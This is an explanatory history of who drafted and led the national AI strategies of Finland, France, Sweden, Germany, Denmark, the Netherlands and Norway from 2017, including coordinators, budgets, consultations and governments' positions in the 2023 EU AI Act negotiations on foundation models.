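# Who wrote and led the national AI strategies of Germany, France, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries, 2017 to 2026

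## The first strategies and their authors in Finland, France, Sweden and Germany, 2017 to 2018

A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for artificial intelligence, covering research, skills, data, business use and rules. It commits money and ministries to this work, but it is not a law. A minister answers for it in cabinet and before parliament. A steering group, a temporary body of outside experts or officials, drafts the plan or oversees it for the minister. Some governments then also appoint a national AI coordinator, an official whose job is to make several ministries carry out the same strategy. Finland, France, Sweden, Germany, Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway have all adopted such strategies since 2017.

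The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use. It bans a few practices, sets strict duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring or medical devices, and sets light duties or none for other systems. Developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, such as the model behind a chatbot, have separate duties. Norway is outside the EU, so the Act applies there only through the European Economic Area agreement, under which Norway adopts EU rules for the single market.

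None of this law existed when the first four governments wrote their plans in 2017 and 2018, so they were fairly unconstrained. They chose very different people to write the plans.

### Finland

Finland went first. At the end of May 2017 its economy minister, Mika Lintilä, appointed a steering group and asked it how Finland could become a frontrunner among countries that apply AI. Computer Weekly's *Finnish government backs national AI development strategy* quotes Lintilä as saying, "We are not hiding our ambition here." The chair was Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia who by then chaired the board of the packaging company Huhtamäki. The OECD records that the group's mandate ran to the end of the government's term, so the same people wrote the plan and then oversaw it for nearly two years.

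*Finland's Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), from the Finnish Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, lists the ten members. Ala-Pietilä's deputy was Ilona Lundström, a senior official in Lintilä's ministry. The other members were the investor Ilkka Kivimäki, Jyrki Nurmi of the car maker Valmet Automotive, Merja Fischer of Staria, Jukka Ryhänen of Combient, Sonja Ängeslevä of the game-software company Unity Technologies, Samuel Kaski, a professor at Aalto University, Antti Vasara, head of the state research centre VTT, and Taina Kulmala of the Prime Minister's Office. Six of the ten came from companies or investment. The secretariat came from the economy and finance ministries, VTT and the innovation funding agency Tekes.

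The group built what it called a network of networks around this core. Mika Vehviläinen of the machinery company Cargotec led a sub-group on expertise and innovation, Kimmo Alkio of the IT company Tieto led one on data and the platform economy, and Osmo Soininvaara led one on society and work. 64 experts took part. A public web survey with seven questions drew 46 answers. One respondent asked whether a fire alarm should be allowed to falsely tell residents on the lower floors not to worry, so that the people above can get out without a crush. Another thought the greatest risk was that Google, IBM or Microsoft would get hold of the nation's health and shopping data.

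The report, whose preface is dated 23 October 2017, proposed eight actions. Most concerned business and the state, including help for companies, wider use of data, an "accelerator" to get organisations started with AI, a research centre of excellence and better public services. The group listed ethics among follow-up questions, on which it promised public discussion and further reports. An appendix advised readers to be critical of "the more fantastical future visions and threat scenarios", because these were still a long way off.

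Koski and Husso (2018) edited *Tekoälyajan työ* ("Work in the age of AI"), the June 2018 report of Finland's AI programme on the economy, employment, skills and ethics. Siina Raskulla dates the programme's final report to 14 March 2019 in *Suomen tekoälyohjelman 2017–2019 eettiset ulottuvuudet*, an article on the programme's ethics. The ministry's English edition, *Leading the way into the age of artificial intelligence* (2019), followed in June. It added three actions to the original eight: prepare for changes in work, steer AI in a "trust-based, human-centred" direction, and prepare for security challenges.

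By then more than a hundred experts had served in the sub-groups. The group on work included three trade union confederations and three employers' organisations. Meeri Haataja of the company Saidot chaired a new ethics group of ten, which included academics and staff from a forestry company, a private health-care provider and a retail chain. The ethics group's most visible product was a voluntary "AI ethics challenge", which more than sixty organisations, among them Microsoft Finland and the tax administration, had accepted by March 2019. The final report urged companies and public bodies to regulate themselves. From 2018 Ala-Pietilä also chaired the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, an advisory body of outside experts.

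### France

Before the Villani report, France had a plan called France IA, which the digital minister Axelle Lemaire initiated. It came out on 21 March 2017, weeks before a presidential election. The new government started again, and Prime Minister Édouard Philippe gave the task to Cédric Villani, a mathematician and newly elected member of parliament, as a parliamentary mission from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018.

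*For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (Villani, 2018) lists six other members of Villani's team. Marc Schoenauer was a senior researcher at Inria, the national institute for computer science, and Bertrand Rondepierre was an engineer at the defence procurement agency. The other four came from the French Digital Council, a government advisory body: its general secretary, Yann Bonnet; its head of legal affairs, Charly Berthet; its head of economic and social affairs, François Levin; and its rapporteur, Anne-Charlotte Cornut. Ten other people assisted them. The team heard from hundreds of experts, gathered contributions online from thousands of citizens, and travelled to Palo Alto, Beijing, Berlin and Tel Aviv, among other places. The report also includes stories by two science-fiction authors.

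Villani's economic argument started from the view that a handful of large foreign firms held most data and that France and Europe were already "cybercolonies" in many respects. He therefore argued that the state should push companies to pool data, force them to open it in some cases, and concentrate on health, the environment, transport, and defence and security. For research, he wanted a network of interdisciplinary AI institutes, a supercomputer, and early-career salaries at least doubled. He wanted France to triple the number of people it trained in AI within three years, and Villani (2018) also set a target for women to make up 40 percent of students in digital subjects. He asked for an interministerial coordinator, with a shared pool of about thirty specialists, to carry out these measures across the ministries.

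The ethics part of Villani's report covers the subject in more detail than any of the other first plans. It starts from the "black box" problem. A programmer can show which hand-written rule led to the refusal of a loan, but nobody can trace how a deep neural network reaches its answer through millions of parameters. Villani thought this intolerable where credit, jobs, housing or justice were at stake. He asked the state to fund research on models that are easier to understand, on clearer user interfaces, and on what makes an explanation satisfying to people. He took this research programme from DARPA, the American defence research agency.

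Since explanations might be slow to arrive, he also wanted a body of certified public experts to audit systems for courts and regulators. They would not always need the source code. To check a recruitment site for bias, for example, they could submit a very large number of CVs from men and women with the same careers and compare the interviews and salaries offered. Developers would have to assess the risk of discrimination in advance, much as data protection law already required for privacy. Victims would be able to win compensation through class actions. A national ethics committee, modelled on the one France had had for health and life sciences since 1983, would advise the government and organise public debate.

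The ethics part of Villani's report mostly proposes regulation that checks AI systems after they are in use, and it does not propose a general licence that a system would need before release. Villani noted with approval that competition and data protection authorities were already moving away from prior control, and he warned that laws take much longer to write than code.

On autonomous weapons, he wrote that humans bear ultimate responsibility for the use of lethal force. But a ban would need a definition, and he thought a broad one would threaten existing weapons while a narrow one would cover nothing. He therefore proposed a scale of autonomy, on which anti-missile systems and torpedoes would not count as lethal autonomous weapons. He wanted France to be able to promote international rules without giving up advanced capabilities beforehand. He also proposed an observatory to monitor the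 spread of such weapons, because the necessary components now came from civilian firms and anyone with a grounding in AI could misuse them.

The ethics part of Villani's report has a section titled "How Do We Stay in Control?", which covers predictive policing, courts and weapons. Villani worried there that a judge might find it easier to follow an algorithm's warning than to study the file and free the prisoner. That would be a real loss of control, though a slow and institutional one. The ethics part does not discuss a capable AI system acting against its operators when they cannot stop it. It comes closest in a clause that sets aside "purely speculative considerations" about existential threats in favour of the everyday algorithms that choose people's news and decide on their credit. In the introduction, Villani had already described the Singularity, the idea that AI will one day far exceed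 human intelligence, as a myth.

President Emmanuel Macron announced France's strategy on 29 March 2018, three weeks after the mission ended, in a speech at the Collège de France in Paris. He committed about 1.5 billion euros of public money up to 2022. The mission's report to the prime minister was not binding, but Macron adopted its proposals for research institutes and a national coordinator, and the government then appointed one.

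### Sweden

Sweden's first strategy has no famous author. On 22 December 2017 the government asked its innovation agency, Vinnova, to map how well Swedish industry and the public sector were using AI and what they could gain from it. Vinnova delivered an interim report on 12 February 2018 (Vinnova, 2018), and the final report was due on 30 April. On 19 March the National Innovation Council devoted a meeting to AI and invited Åsa Zetterberg, the government's chief digital officer (Swedish Government, *Artificial intelligence will strengthen Sweden's welfare and competitiveness*, 2018).

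Sweden's strategy appeared in May, weeks after Vinnova's deadline. *National approach to artificial intelligence* (2018), from the Ministry of Enterprise and Innovation (Näringsdepartementet), is a brochure of about a dozen pages on four areas: education and training, research, innovation and use, and "framework and infrastructure". Its definition of AI comes from Vinnova's interim report. The responsible minister was Mikael Damberg, whose press secretary was the contact on the ministry's release. On 16 May the digital minister, Peter Eriksson, launched an AI collaboration to be based at Lindholmen Science Park in Gothenburg, according to AI Sweden's *Sweden will create a leading international environment for collaboration on AI* (2018).

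According to *A Comparison of AI Policies and Programmes* (Burden, Stenberg and colleagues, 2023), Sweden wanted to be the best country in the world at applying AI, an aim very close to Lintilä's. But its strategy, *Nationell inriktning för artificiell intelligens*, was more a statement of direction than a programme, and the European Commission's *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes it as a reference for future policies. Its section on risk is brief and sensible, stating that AI can lead to discrimination, reduced trust, economic damage and effects on the working of democracy. The ministry's press release was more cheerful and gave the example of the town of Trelleborg, where the municipality used AI to process applications for income support and, the ministry reported, moved more people than ever from benefits into work.

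More systematic thinking about rules came afterwards, from a government committee on policy development that started work in October 2018 under Jon Simonsson. He was a former entrepreneur who had headed the innovation section in Damberg's ministry. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that monitors automated decisions, noted that the committee's final report was due only at the end of 2021.

### Germany

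Three ministers from two parties led Germany's strategy: the economy minister, Peter Altmaier, and the research minister, Anja Karliczek, both Christian Democrats, and the labour minister, Hubertus Heil, a Social Democrat. Their ministries had mostly worked on AI separately until the new coalition took office in 2018. The cabinet adopted key points on 18 July that year, and the finished strategy came out on 15 November, after the ministries had held consultations.

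The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) promised around 3 billion euros through 2025. The 2019 budget supplied the first 500 million, for that year and the following ones, and the government expected business, science and the federal states to at least double the total. The summary attributes every measure to "the Federal Government", but the interests of individual ministries are easy to see. For research, Karliczek's field, the strategy offered a network of at least twelve centres and at least 100 new professorships. For business, Altmaier's field, it planned "AI trainers" who would contact at least 1,000 companies a year, test beds, venture capital, and twice the budget for a start-up programme. Heil's ministry was responsible for the observatory that would study AI's effects on work and society. Its influence also shows in the plans for further training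 of employees and in the promise to protect the say of works councils, the elected staff bodies in German firms, when an employer introduces AI.

The government limited the strategy to "weak" AI, meaning systems that solve specific problems, and excluded "strong" AI, which it defined as having intellectual abilities equal to or beyond those of humans. For ethics, it planned to rely mainly on recommendations from a Data Ethics Commission and a study commission of the Bundestag, which had begun work a few weeks earlier and had not finished when the strategy came out. The government planned to develop the strategy further from the beginning of 2020, and the update appeared in December 2020.

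The German ministries invited comments online and found them "broadly in line" with their own key points. Jones (2022), in *Towards Civil Strategization of AI in Germany*, helps to explain this agreement by showing who took part. Most of the 91 online contributors were companies, industry and labour groups or research institutions, and less than a tenth were independent civil society organisations. The ministries then invited 142 people to six expert forums, each of which met once, between 12 and 21 September. Only one independent civil society participant attended, in the forum on labour. The online consultation closed on 30 September, which left the drafters about six weeks to finish the strategy.

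For what he calls a survey, Jones listed the German civil society organisations that work on AI, compared their published concerns with the strategy and its 2019 and 2020 successors, and interviewed three representatives of organisations that had taken part. He did not use a questionnaire. The study points to several reasons for civil society's weak influence. The ministries chose guests on what interviewees called a who-knows-who basis. Small organisations lacked the staff and time for the lunches and receptions where companies made their case. The ministries wrote the final text and divided the money in private, and their only follow-up was to circulate minutes.

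Rivalry between ministries mattered too. The two Christian Democratic ministries organised the consultation at first, and one interviewee credited the arrival of Heil's labour ministry for what participation there was. Another interviewee thought the labour ministry itself had little influence on the strategy, so its allies outside government could hardly expect more. This interviewee said civil society concerns appeared mainly in the headlines.

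The three interviews are weak evidence because there are so few and all came from the side that felt left out. Jones spoke to no ministry officials and concedes that without them it is hard to tell what influence anyone had. Much of the interview material also concerns the second round of forums, in June 2020, when more civil society groups took part. The attendance figures are stronger evidence for 2018, and they are clear enough to support his main point without the interviews.

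### Who was in the room

The three larger efforts differed in who did the writing. In Finland, business people formed a majority of the steering group and worked closely with officials. In France, Villani's team consisted of one politician from the president's party, a researcher, a defence engineer and four staff of an advisory council, with no company representative. In Germany, the ministries did the drafting themselves and consulted outsiders.

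German drafters worked for ministers who could put a sum in the federal budget, whereas Ala-Pietilä and Villani could only recommend spending. Villani's ideas advanced quickly because Macron adopted them, and might not have advanced otherwise. The Finnish group had the advantage of time, so it could publish an incomplete plan in 2017, admit that it had not dealt with work, ethics or security, and bring in people who knew about those subjects.

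Workers had a voice in Finland, where unions had seats in a sub-group but none on the steering group, and in Germany, where they had a sympathetic minister. French unions had no one on Villani's team. Consumer and civil rights organisations fared worst, with no seat on the Finnish steering group or the French team and barely any presence in Germany, even as guests. Villani still wrote at length about their subjects, including discrimination, mass surveillance and the rights of groups. None of his six colleagues was a campaigner, but he had at least read campaigners' work.

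The three drafting bodies also had no members from organisations devoted to the safety of advanced AI. All three dismissed the long-term risks or left them out. The Finns treated them as fantastical, Villani treated them as speculative, and the Germans defined AI in a way that excluded them. It is doubtful that different members would have changed this, since many experts, according to Villani, thought machines able to adapt to any situation as a human does were a long way off and very unlikely.

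## The Dutch, Danish and Norwegian strategies and the first revisions, 2019 to 2022

Governments writing AI strategies in 2019 could draw on work already done at the European level. In December 2018 the European Commission asked every member state to work on an AI plan, and the expert group that Finland's Pekka Ala-Pietilä chaired in Brussels drafted ethics guidelines, which it finished in April 2019. Denmark and the Netherlands both used the guidelines. They wrote more about ethics than Sweden or Germany had in 2018, but neither was in a hurry to turn ethical principles into law.

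### Denmark

Denmark's Ministry of Finance and Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs released their *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* at the Danish Digital Summit on 14 March 2019. Four ministers promoted it in the business ministry's press release, *Denmark should be a frontrunner in responsible development* (2019). Rasmus Jarlov, the business minister, expected the strategy to benefit "companies in particular". Sophie Løhde, the minister for public sector innovation, wanted AI to do routine tasks for caseworkers, and Ellen Trane Nørby, the health minister, wanted it to help doctors with diagnosis. Only Tommy Ahlers, the minister for higher education and science, spoke of "hazardous elements" in the technology.

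The plan's 24 initiatives shared only 60 million kroner, less than ten million euros, for 2019 to 2027, although the 2019 budget had separately set aside 295 million kroner for research into digital technologies. Many of the initiatives were small and practical. One was a free collection of Danish text and speech, because developers mostly built language software for English. Another was the release of five public datasets without personal data.

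The two ministries set six ethical principles: self-determination, dignity, responsibility, explainability, equality and justice, and development. They based these on the advice of a Danish expert group on data ethics and on the draft EU guidelines. Responsibility meant that it should always be possible to hold a human responsible for a decision that AI makes or supports. Explainability meant that people could trace and explain such a decision, but the ministries did not ask companies to disclose their algorithms in full, since these might be trade secrets. They expected more openness from public authorities. The sixth principle, development, mainly encourages people to use AI for better public services and business growth.

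The government promised a working group of several ministries to examine whether existing law was adequate. It gave the example of a crash involving a self-driving car, where the driver, the manufacturer or the software developer might be liable. The group could recommend guidelines, or new laws at national or EU level. The only definite legislative proposal was an amendment to the Financial Statements Act that would make the largest companies report on their data-ethics policy. The government also planned a voluntary data-ethics label and a Data Ethics Council, which would make recommendations and encourage public debate.

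In the Danish plan, safety mostly meant security against attackers. The ministries worried that criminals or hostile states could use AI to automate cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or could corrupt the data a system relied on. They promised a study of these risks, as well as model contract terms that authorities could impose on suppliers.

The Danish government was more open-minded about future systems than the Finns or Villani had been. It thought AI would probably learn to do tasks in several different areas in the "slightly longer term", and gave the example of a housekeeping robot that learns to vacuum without separate programming for each job. It could not tell whether computers would ever reason at a human level. It thought Denmark should help develop this broader AI, but limited the strategy to the technology of the day.

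### The Netherlands

Mona Keijzer, the state secretary for economic affairs and climate, sent the *Strategisch Actieplan voor Artificiële Intelligentie* to parliament on 8 October 2019. Her covering letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2019), went out on behalf of seven other members of the government as well, from the ministries of justice, social affairs, education and the interior. It sets out three tracks:

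- use the social and economic opportunities of AI, mainly through cooperation between government and business;
- create the right conditions, such as research, skills, usable data and fast networks;
- strengthen the foundations, by which the cabinet meant fundamental rights, public trust, open markets and national security.

Business groups influenced the plan from early on. According to the Dutch IT magazine Computable, the employers' federation VNO-NCW and the small-business federation MKB-Nederland initiated a national AI coalition, and the government drew up the plan with that coalition. In the plan, the cabinet credited a public-private group called Taskforce AI. It also named the group's white paper and *AI voor Nederland*, a November 2018 report by VNO-NCW and others, as important building blocks. The passage on why the Netherlands had to move faster cites *AI voor Nederland* four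 times and no other source.

The Netherlands AI Coalition officially started on the day the plan came out. It had 65 members, including the economy ministry, and hoped to raise two billion euros of public and private money over seven years, according to Computable. The government was spending 64 million euros on AI in 2019 and wanted to double that. The coalition published its own action agenda the same month (NL AI Coalitie, 2019). It considered a strong knowledge base and enough talent essential, and both also appear in the cabinet's second track. In her letter, Keijzer left the success of the first track largely to companies, which would decide whether the country led or followed.

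The cabinet discussed rights at more length in two other letters it sent to parliament the same day. Kajsa Ollongren, the interior minister, signed the one on public values and human rights, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2019). She coordinated policy on AI and fundamental rights, while every other minister remained responsible for these rights in their own field. Her letter describes the risks to six values: non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, human dignity, personal autonomy and a fair trial. Ollongren admitted that existing measures were scattered and sometimes overlapped. Her ministry would set up a platform for public bodies to share knowledge, and would use real cases to work out how developers could build a value into a system, starting with non-discrimination.

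Ollongren confined the letter to "narrow" AI, which does a single task. She left out artificial general intelligence, which can perform general tasks, on the grounds that it existed only in theory and that experts disagreed strongly about whether and when it would arrive. This reasoning is a little weak, since disagreement among experts is also a reason to prepare for more than one outcome, but she was at least explicit about the omission.

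The third letter, which the Tweede Kamer (2019) also published, dealt with the government's own use of data analysis. It gave the minister for legal protection, Sander Dekker, general responsibility for rules on AI and algorithms covering transparency, verifiability and legal protection. Dekker also defended data analysis, arguing that human judgement was not neutral or always right either, and that patterns in data could expose existing prejudice.

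Three cabinet members shared responsibility for AI, and none was ready to propose a general AI law. In the action plan, the cabinet asked that outsiders be able to check AI systems in many cases where the systems had legal effects, greatly affected people or society, or left little room for human intervention. Companies could allow this through audits, explanations or quality labels. If they did too little, the cabinet might consider further regulation. It pointed to financial trading, where EU rules already required that a human be able to shut down a malfunctioning algorithm. It also promised to investigate whether supervisors were equipped to oversee algorithms, and it preferred to settle questions of liability at European level.

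Ollongren was even more cautious, and thought it too early to judge whether standards and audits worked or were desirable, let alone to make them compulsory. A year later, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2020), the responsible ministers described their policy as a "learning approach". By then the government had issued guidelines for its own data analysis, and the ministers planned to consider in early 2021 whether to make parts of them law.

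### Norway and Finland

Norway adopted its *Nasjonal strategi for kunstig intelligens* in January 2020. According to the Danish Ministry of Finance and Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs, the Nordic and Baltic countries had already agreed to cooperate on digital skills, access to data and ethical guidelines for AI. The ministries also said Norway was among the countries investing in language technology.

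Finland launched its second AI programme, the Artificial Intelligence 4.0 Programme, in November 2020, according to *National AI Strategies in the Nordic Countries*, an overview by the Nordic research funder NordForsk. The programme's purpose was to promote the development and introduction of AI and other digital technology. Funding for the first programme's priorities was still under way, with 100 million euros over four years for AI in business and 8.3 million for the Finnish Centre for Artificial Intelligence from 2019 to 2022.

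### Germany

In December 2020 the German Federal Government (2020) published the strategy update it had planned since 2018, again in the name of the whole government. The ministries had gathered advice in seven expert forums, on research, industry, mobility, health and care, the environment, the transfer of research to business, and rules for AI at work and in society.

The largest change had come six months earlier, in June 2020, when the governing coalition raised planned spending on AI from 3 to 5 billion euros by 2025 as part of its economic package for the pandemic. It wanted the money for uses including supercomputers, research centres and links between these centres and regional business. Officials were still drafting the plan to allocate the extra 2 billion when the update appeared.

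The government had also become less exact about one of its earlier promises. In 2018 it had promised a network of at least twelve research centres. By 2020 it had six, and the target had become at least twelve "centres and hubs". It merely repeated its goal of 100 new professorships. Companies were also slow to adopt AI. A survey cited by the government found that only about six percent of them used it.

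On regulation, the government could now draw on the two reports it had been waiting for in 2018. The Data Ethics Commission had delivered 75 recommendations in October 2019, and the Bundestag's study commission had reported a year later. In February 2020 the European Commission had also published a White Paper with options for EU rules on AI. The German government supported the White Paper's approach of first checking whether existing law covered the risks and could be enforced, and then amending or adding to it where necessary. It wanted common principles across the EU and transparency that matched the risk. It warned that where AI had great potential for innovation, regulation "must be careful to encourage rather than hamper innovation".

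The German idea of safety came from engineering. The government wanted to extend the standards, testing, certification and market surveillance that already applied to machines, and it insisted that AI must not weaken protection against accidents at work. It also planned IT security standards that would vary with a system's purpose. This safety policy was more developed than the Danish or Dutch one and well suited to faults in machines such as robot arms, but it is less clear how inspectors would test a system whose uses nobody could list in advance. Military and security uses stayed with the ministries responsible for them.

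### France's coordinator

In 2019 France already had the AI strategy that President Macron had announced, and needed someone to make the ministries carry it out. This was the job of Bertrand Pailhès, the first national coordinator for AI, who worked in the state's digital directorate, under the Prime Minister. The national audit court dates the first coordinator's term from February 2018 to November 2019, although Pailhès remembered arriving somewhat later in 2018.

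Bertrand Pailhès described his post as national AI coordinator to a parliamentary office on science and technology on 26 September 2019. Cédric Villani, who had recommended creating the post, asked many of the questions. According to the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle* (2019), the ministries for research, the economy, health, the armed forces and public administration each had a team of five to ten people for AI. Pailhès brought these teams together, checked that they did what the government had announced, and tracked some sixty measures in a spreadsheet. Once a ministry had started on a measure, he left it "a certain autonomy" and tried to make sure that its work did not contradict another ministry's. Some administrations began AI projects without telling him. He did not seem to mind,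 and said it was not his role to build a huge reporting system.

Pailhès also handled what he called "orphan" subjects, such as ethics, which belonged to no ministry. Much of his work on ethics was diplomatic. France and Canada were setting up the Global Partnership on AI, an international body of experts that he compared to the IPCC, the UN climate panel. In France, he was preparing an eighteen-month trial of an AI ethics committee within the national bioethics committee, beginning with self-driving vehicles, medical diagnosis and chatbots. He told the members that the incoming president of the European Commission had promised an AI law within her first hundred days. He expected the debate to be about how to set a European standard without harming European companies.

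Pailhès often had no figures when Villani asked for them. The government wanted to double the number of AI students, but he could not say how many there were. He could say only that the number of master's programmes in AI had grown from about eighteen in 2015 to thirty-five in 2018. He did not know how much France as a whole was investing in AI, and he conceded that the government had no major instrument for spreading AI through the economy. Villani concluded that everything was moving forward, but at uneven speeds.

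Pailhès left in November 2019, and in March 2020 the government moved the coordinator's post to the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, to give more weight to industry and the spread of AI in business. The Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) describes a very small team there, essentially the coordinator and one deputy. More than twenty bodies were directly involved in steering or carrying out the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, and their roles were not always defined.

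The auditors also compared the funding the state had planned for this phase with the amount it finally committed. Their figures are approximate because officials had kept incomplete records.

| Part of the strategy | Programmed (million euros) | Committed (million euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
| Public administration and data | 154 | 204 |
| Economy | 390 | 114 |
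| Higher education, except doctorates | 128 | 0 |
| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 |

The table helps explain why the coordinator had so little power. Research and defence made up three quarters of the money committed. From June 2019 the research institute Inria coordinated the research part, and the armed forces ministry ran the defence part so separately that the auditors did not consider it integrated into the strategy. Two agencies, the research funder ANR and the public investment bank Bpifrance, organised the calls for projects and paid out grants. The coordinator chaired a committee of nine ministries but controlled neither the budget nor the staff, and so could do little more than persuade and remind.

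The result was clearest in teaching. Pailhès called it a priority in 2019, but universities were autonomous and a partly independent council wrote the school curriculum. The state then spent nothing on the higher education part. After more than two years of preparation, it also cancelled a separate 77-million-euro research programme on digital technology in education. The prime minister had announced the programme's launch in October 2021.

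A stronger coordinator would probably not have solved everything. The economy part was run by the powerful enterprise directorate, where the coordinator had been based since 2020, and it still spent less than a third of its money. Research did well under Inria and the universities. Four new AI institutes brought together 150 research chairs, though they were not fully running until 2021, and the state more than doubled the computing power of its new Jean Zay supercomputer by June 2022.

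The coordinator could have tracked this. In 2019 Pailhès was still working with Inria on indicators to measure the strategy's effects. The government launched the second phase without evaluating the first. In April 2023 the auditors found that officials had gradually stopped collecting indicators and had not replaced them with another measure of performance.

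## Ministers' positions on the EU AI Act and on AI safety, 2020 to 2024

By 2020 the European Commission was preparing the AI law that Pailhès had told French members of parliament to expect, and the ministers behind the national strategies had to say how strict it should be. Denmark and 13 other EU member states, not including Germany, gave a joint answer in an October 2020 position paper, *Innovative and Trustworthy AI*. Simon Kollerup, the business minister, signed for Denmark; Mika Lintilä for Finland; Cédric O, the secretary of state for digital affairs, for France; Mona Keijzer for the Netherlands; and Krister Nilsson, a state secretary for foreign trade, for Sweden.

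The ministers accepted that the EU might need a new law, but only for serious risks that existing law did not cover. They said high-risk AI should be "the exception rather than the rule". They wanted the Commission to consider how severe and how likely the harm could be, as well as a system's sector and application, because classifying by sector and application alone would probably put too many systems in the high-risk category. For everything else they preferred "soft law", such as self-regulation, technical standards and a voluntary European label that would show buyers which products to trust. They thought a label would give European companies an advantage over foreign competitors.

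The label closely resembled the data-ethics label Denmark had planned in 2019, and Danish officials had done preparatory work. In June 2020 the D9+ (2020), a group of EU states that cooperate on digital policy, had announced it would seek a joint position with other members. In its own comments, the Danish Government was more specific about the dangers. It wanted EU rules to address discriminatory decisions and physical injuries, especially irreversible ones.

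### From the first proposal to foundation models

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It sorted systems by their use, much as the fourteen governments had wanted. General-purpose models were a side issue until ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version of the Act with duties for the developers of foundation models, as general-purpose AI models were usually called at the time.

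Jean-Noël Barrot, then France's digital minister, called Parliament's position "excessive", according to AI Business' *France*. He wanted Europe to develop its own rivals to ChatGPT and feared that the rules would prevent this. He did not object to the original idea of the Act, and once told the Assemblée nationale with some pride that Europe would soon be the first democracy to set out which uses of AI it banned, allowed on conditions or left free.

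France also wanted more freedom for the police. Citing a source quoted by the investigative outlet Disclose, an opposition deputy later told the Assemblée nationale that France alone had asked for the Act to exclude law enforcement completely. The claim is second-hand and comes from a political opponent, but policing was among the last points negotiators disagreed on in December 2023.

### The paper of November 2023

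In October 2023 Spain suggested three tiers of rules while chairing the Council, the body where member states negotiate EU laws. All foundation models would have to meet transparency requirements. "Very capable" models, identified by the amount of computation used to train them, would have further duties. The third tier would cover general-purpose systems with very large numbers of users.

The German foundation model developer Aleph Alpha, two smaller companies and an industry association objected to the second tier in the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). They argued that computation had no bearing on a model's risk, that any fixed threshold would soon be out of date, and that developers could easily get around it. The last two points were reasonable, but the first was too strong, because models trained with more computation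 had generally been more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm.

The companies did not reject tiers altogether. They proposed instead that developers who published their models and documentation of the risks would have few other duties. Developers who kept their models closed would have to let approved outsiders attack the models before release (red-teaming) and would face regular independent audits afterwards.

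Arthur Mensch, the head of the French start-up Mistral AI, opposed regulating models as such. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2023) reposted. Mensch compared a language model to the programming language C. He argued that people can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware rather than the language.

IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reports that at a technical meeting on 10 November, France, Germany and other large countries asked for the proposed approach to foundation models to be withdrawn. Parliament's representatives walked out together because, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), Spain no longer had a clear mandate to negotiate for the member states. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP in *After unexpected roadblock,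 AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that, as he left the room, he would have put the Act's chances at 10 percent at most.

About a week later, the governments of Italy, France and Germany set out their position in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a two-page "non-paper" (an informal text for negotiators) that named no ministers. They argued that the risks came from how people applied AI systems, not from the technology itself. They therefore accepted rules for general-purpose systems, such as chatbots, but opposed "un-tested norms" for the models inside them. They also rejected a two-tier approach.

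In place of binding rules they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". It would have worked as follows:

- Every developer of a foundation model would publish a model card, a document describing the model's size, intended use and limits, along with the results of bias studies and security tests.
- A European AI governance body could help to write guidelines and check the cards.
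- Companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would make suspected violations public.
- Nobody would face sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct this, the EU could introduce sanctions after an observation period and an impact assessment.

In Germany, the economy and digital ministries shared responsibility for the subject. Their ministers, Robert Habeck and Volker Wissing, represented Germany in the negotiations, according to DailyAI. Wissing was more outspoken in public. According to Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), he told Reuters that if Europe wanted to play in the top league, "we need to regulate the applications and not the technology." Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in Habeck's ministry, said the proposal balanced opportunities and risks in an area that was still legally and technically undefined.

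Many observers attributed the governments' change of position to pressure from domestic companies. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, noted that the German government enthusiastically supported Aleph Alpha, whose investors included SAP and Bosch, and that Cédric O, a close ally of President Macron, was leading Mistral's lobbying. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) also saw such pressure behind what it called a U-turn.

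Lobbying was clearly important but does not explain everything. The French government had favoured self-regulation since at least 2020, before Mistral existed, so "U-turn" is a poor description of its position. Rejecting tiers is also odd if the only aim was to help small European companies, since strict duties for the largest models alone would have fallen mostly on American companies. According to Euronews, the governments answered that customers might trust European providers less if weaker rules applied to them. Germany's proposal was also softer than what its own champion, Aleph Alpha, had offered a month earlier, when the company accepted outside testing and audits for closed models.

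### Objections from Parliament and researchers

Axel Voss rejected the paper within days. He argued that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for other companies, which Parliament was already asking for. If so, it seems the governments would have gained only a delay in enforcement by leaving these duties out of the law. A Parliament discussion paper also rejected pure self-regulation, according to *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* by Open Future, a group that campaigns for openness online. Open Future also quoted Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, as saying that neither Big Tech nor Mistral represented the public interest.

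On 28 November AI experts wrote to the German government that a weakened or failed Act would be "a historic failure". An essay in Verfassungsblog (2023), which reported the letter, dismissed the three governments' proposal as lofty principles with no external check and no sanctions. This was a little unfair, since the proposal provided for a supervisory body and later sanctions, although the body only "could" check the model cards and sanctions would have needed further legislation. The next day Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, called the choice between innovation and regulation a false dichotomy, in ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023).

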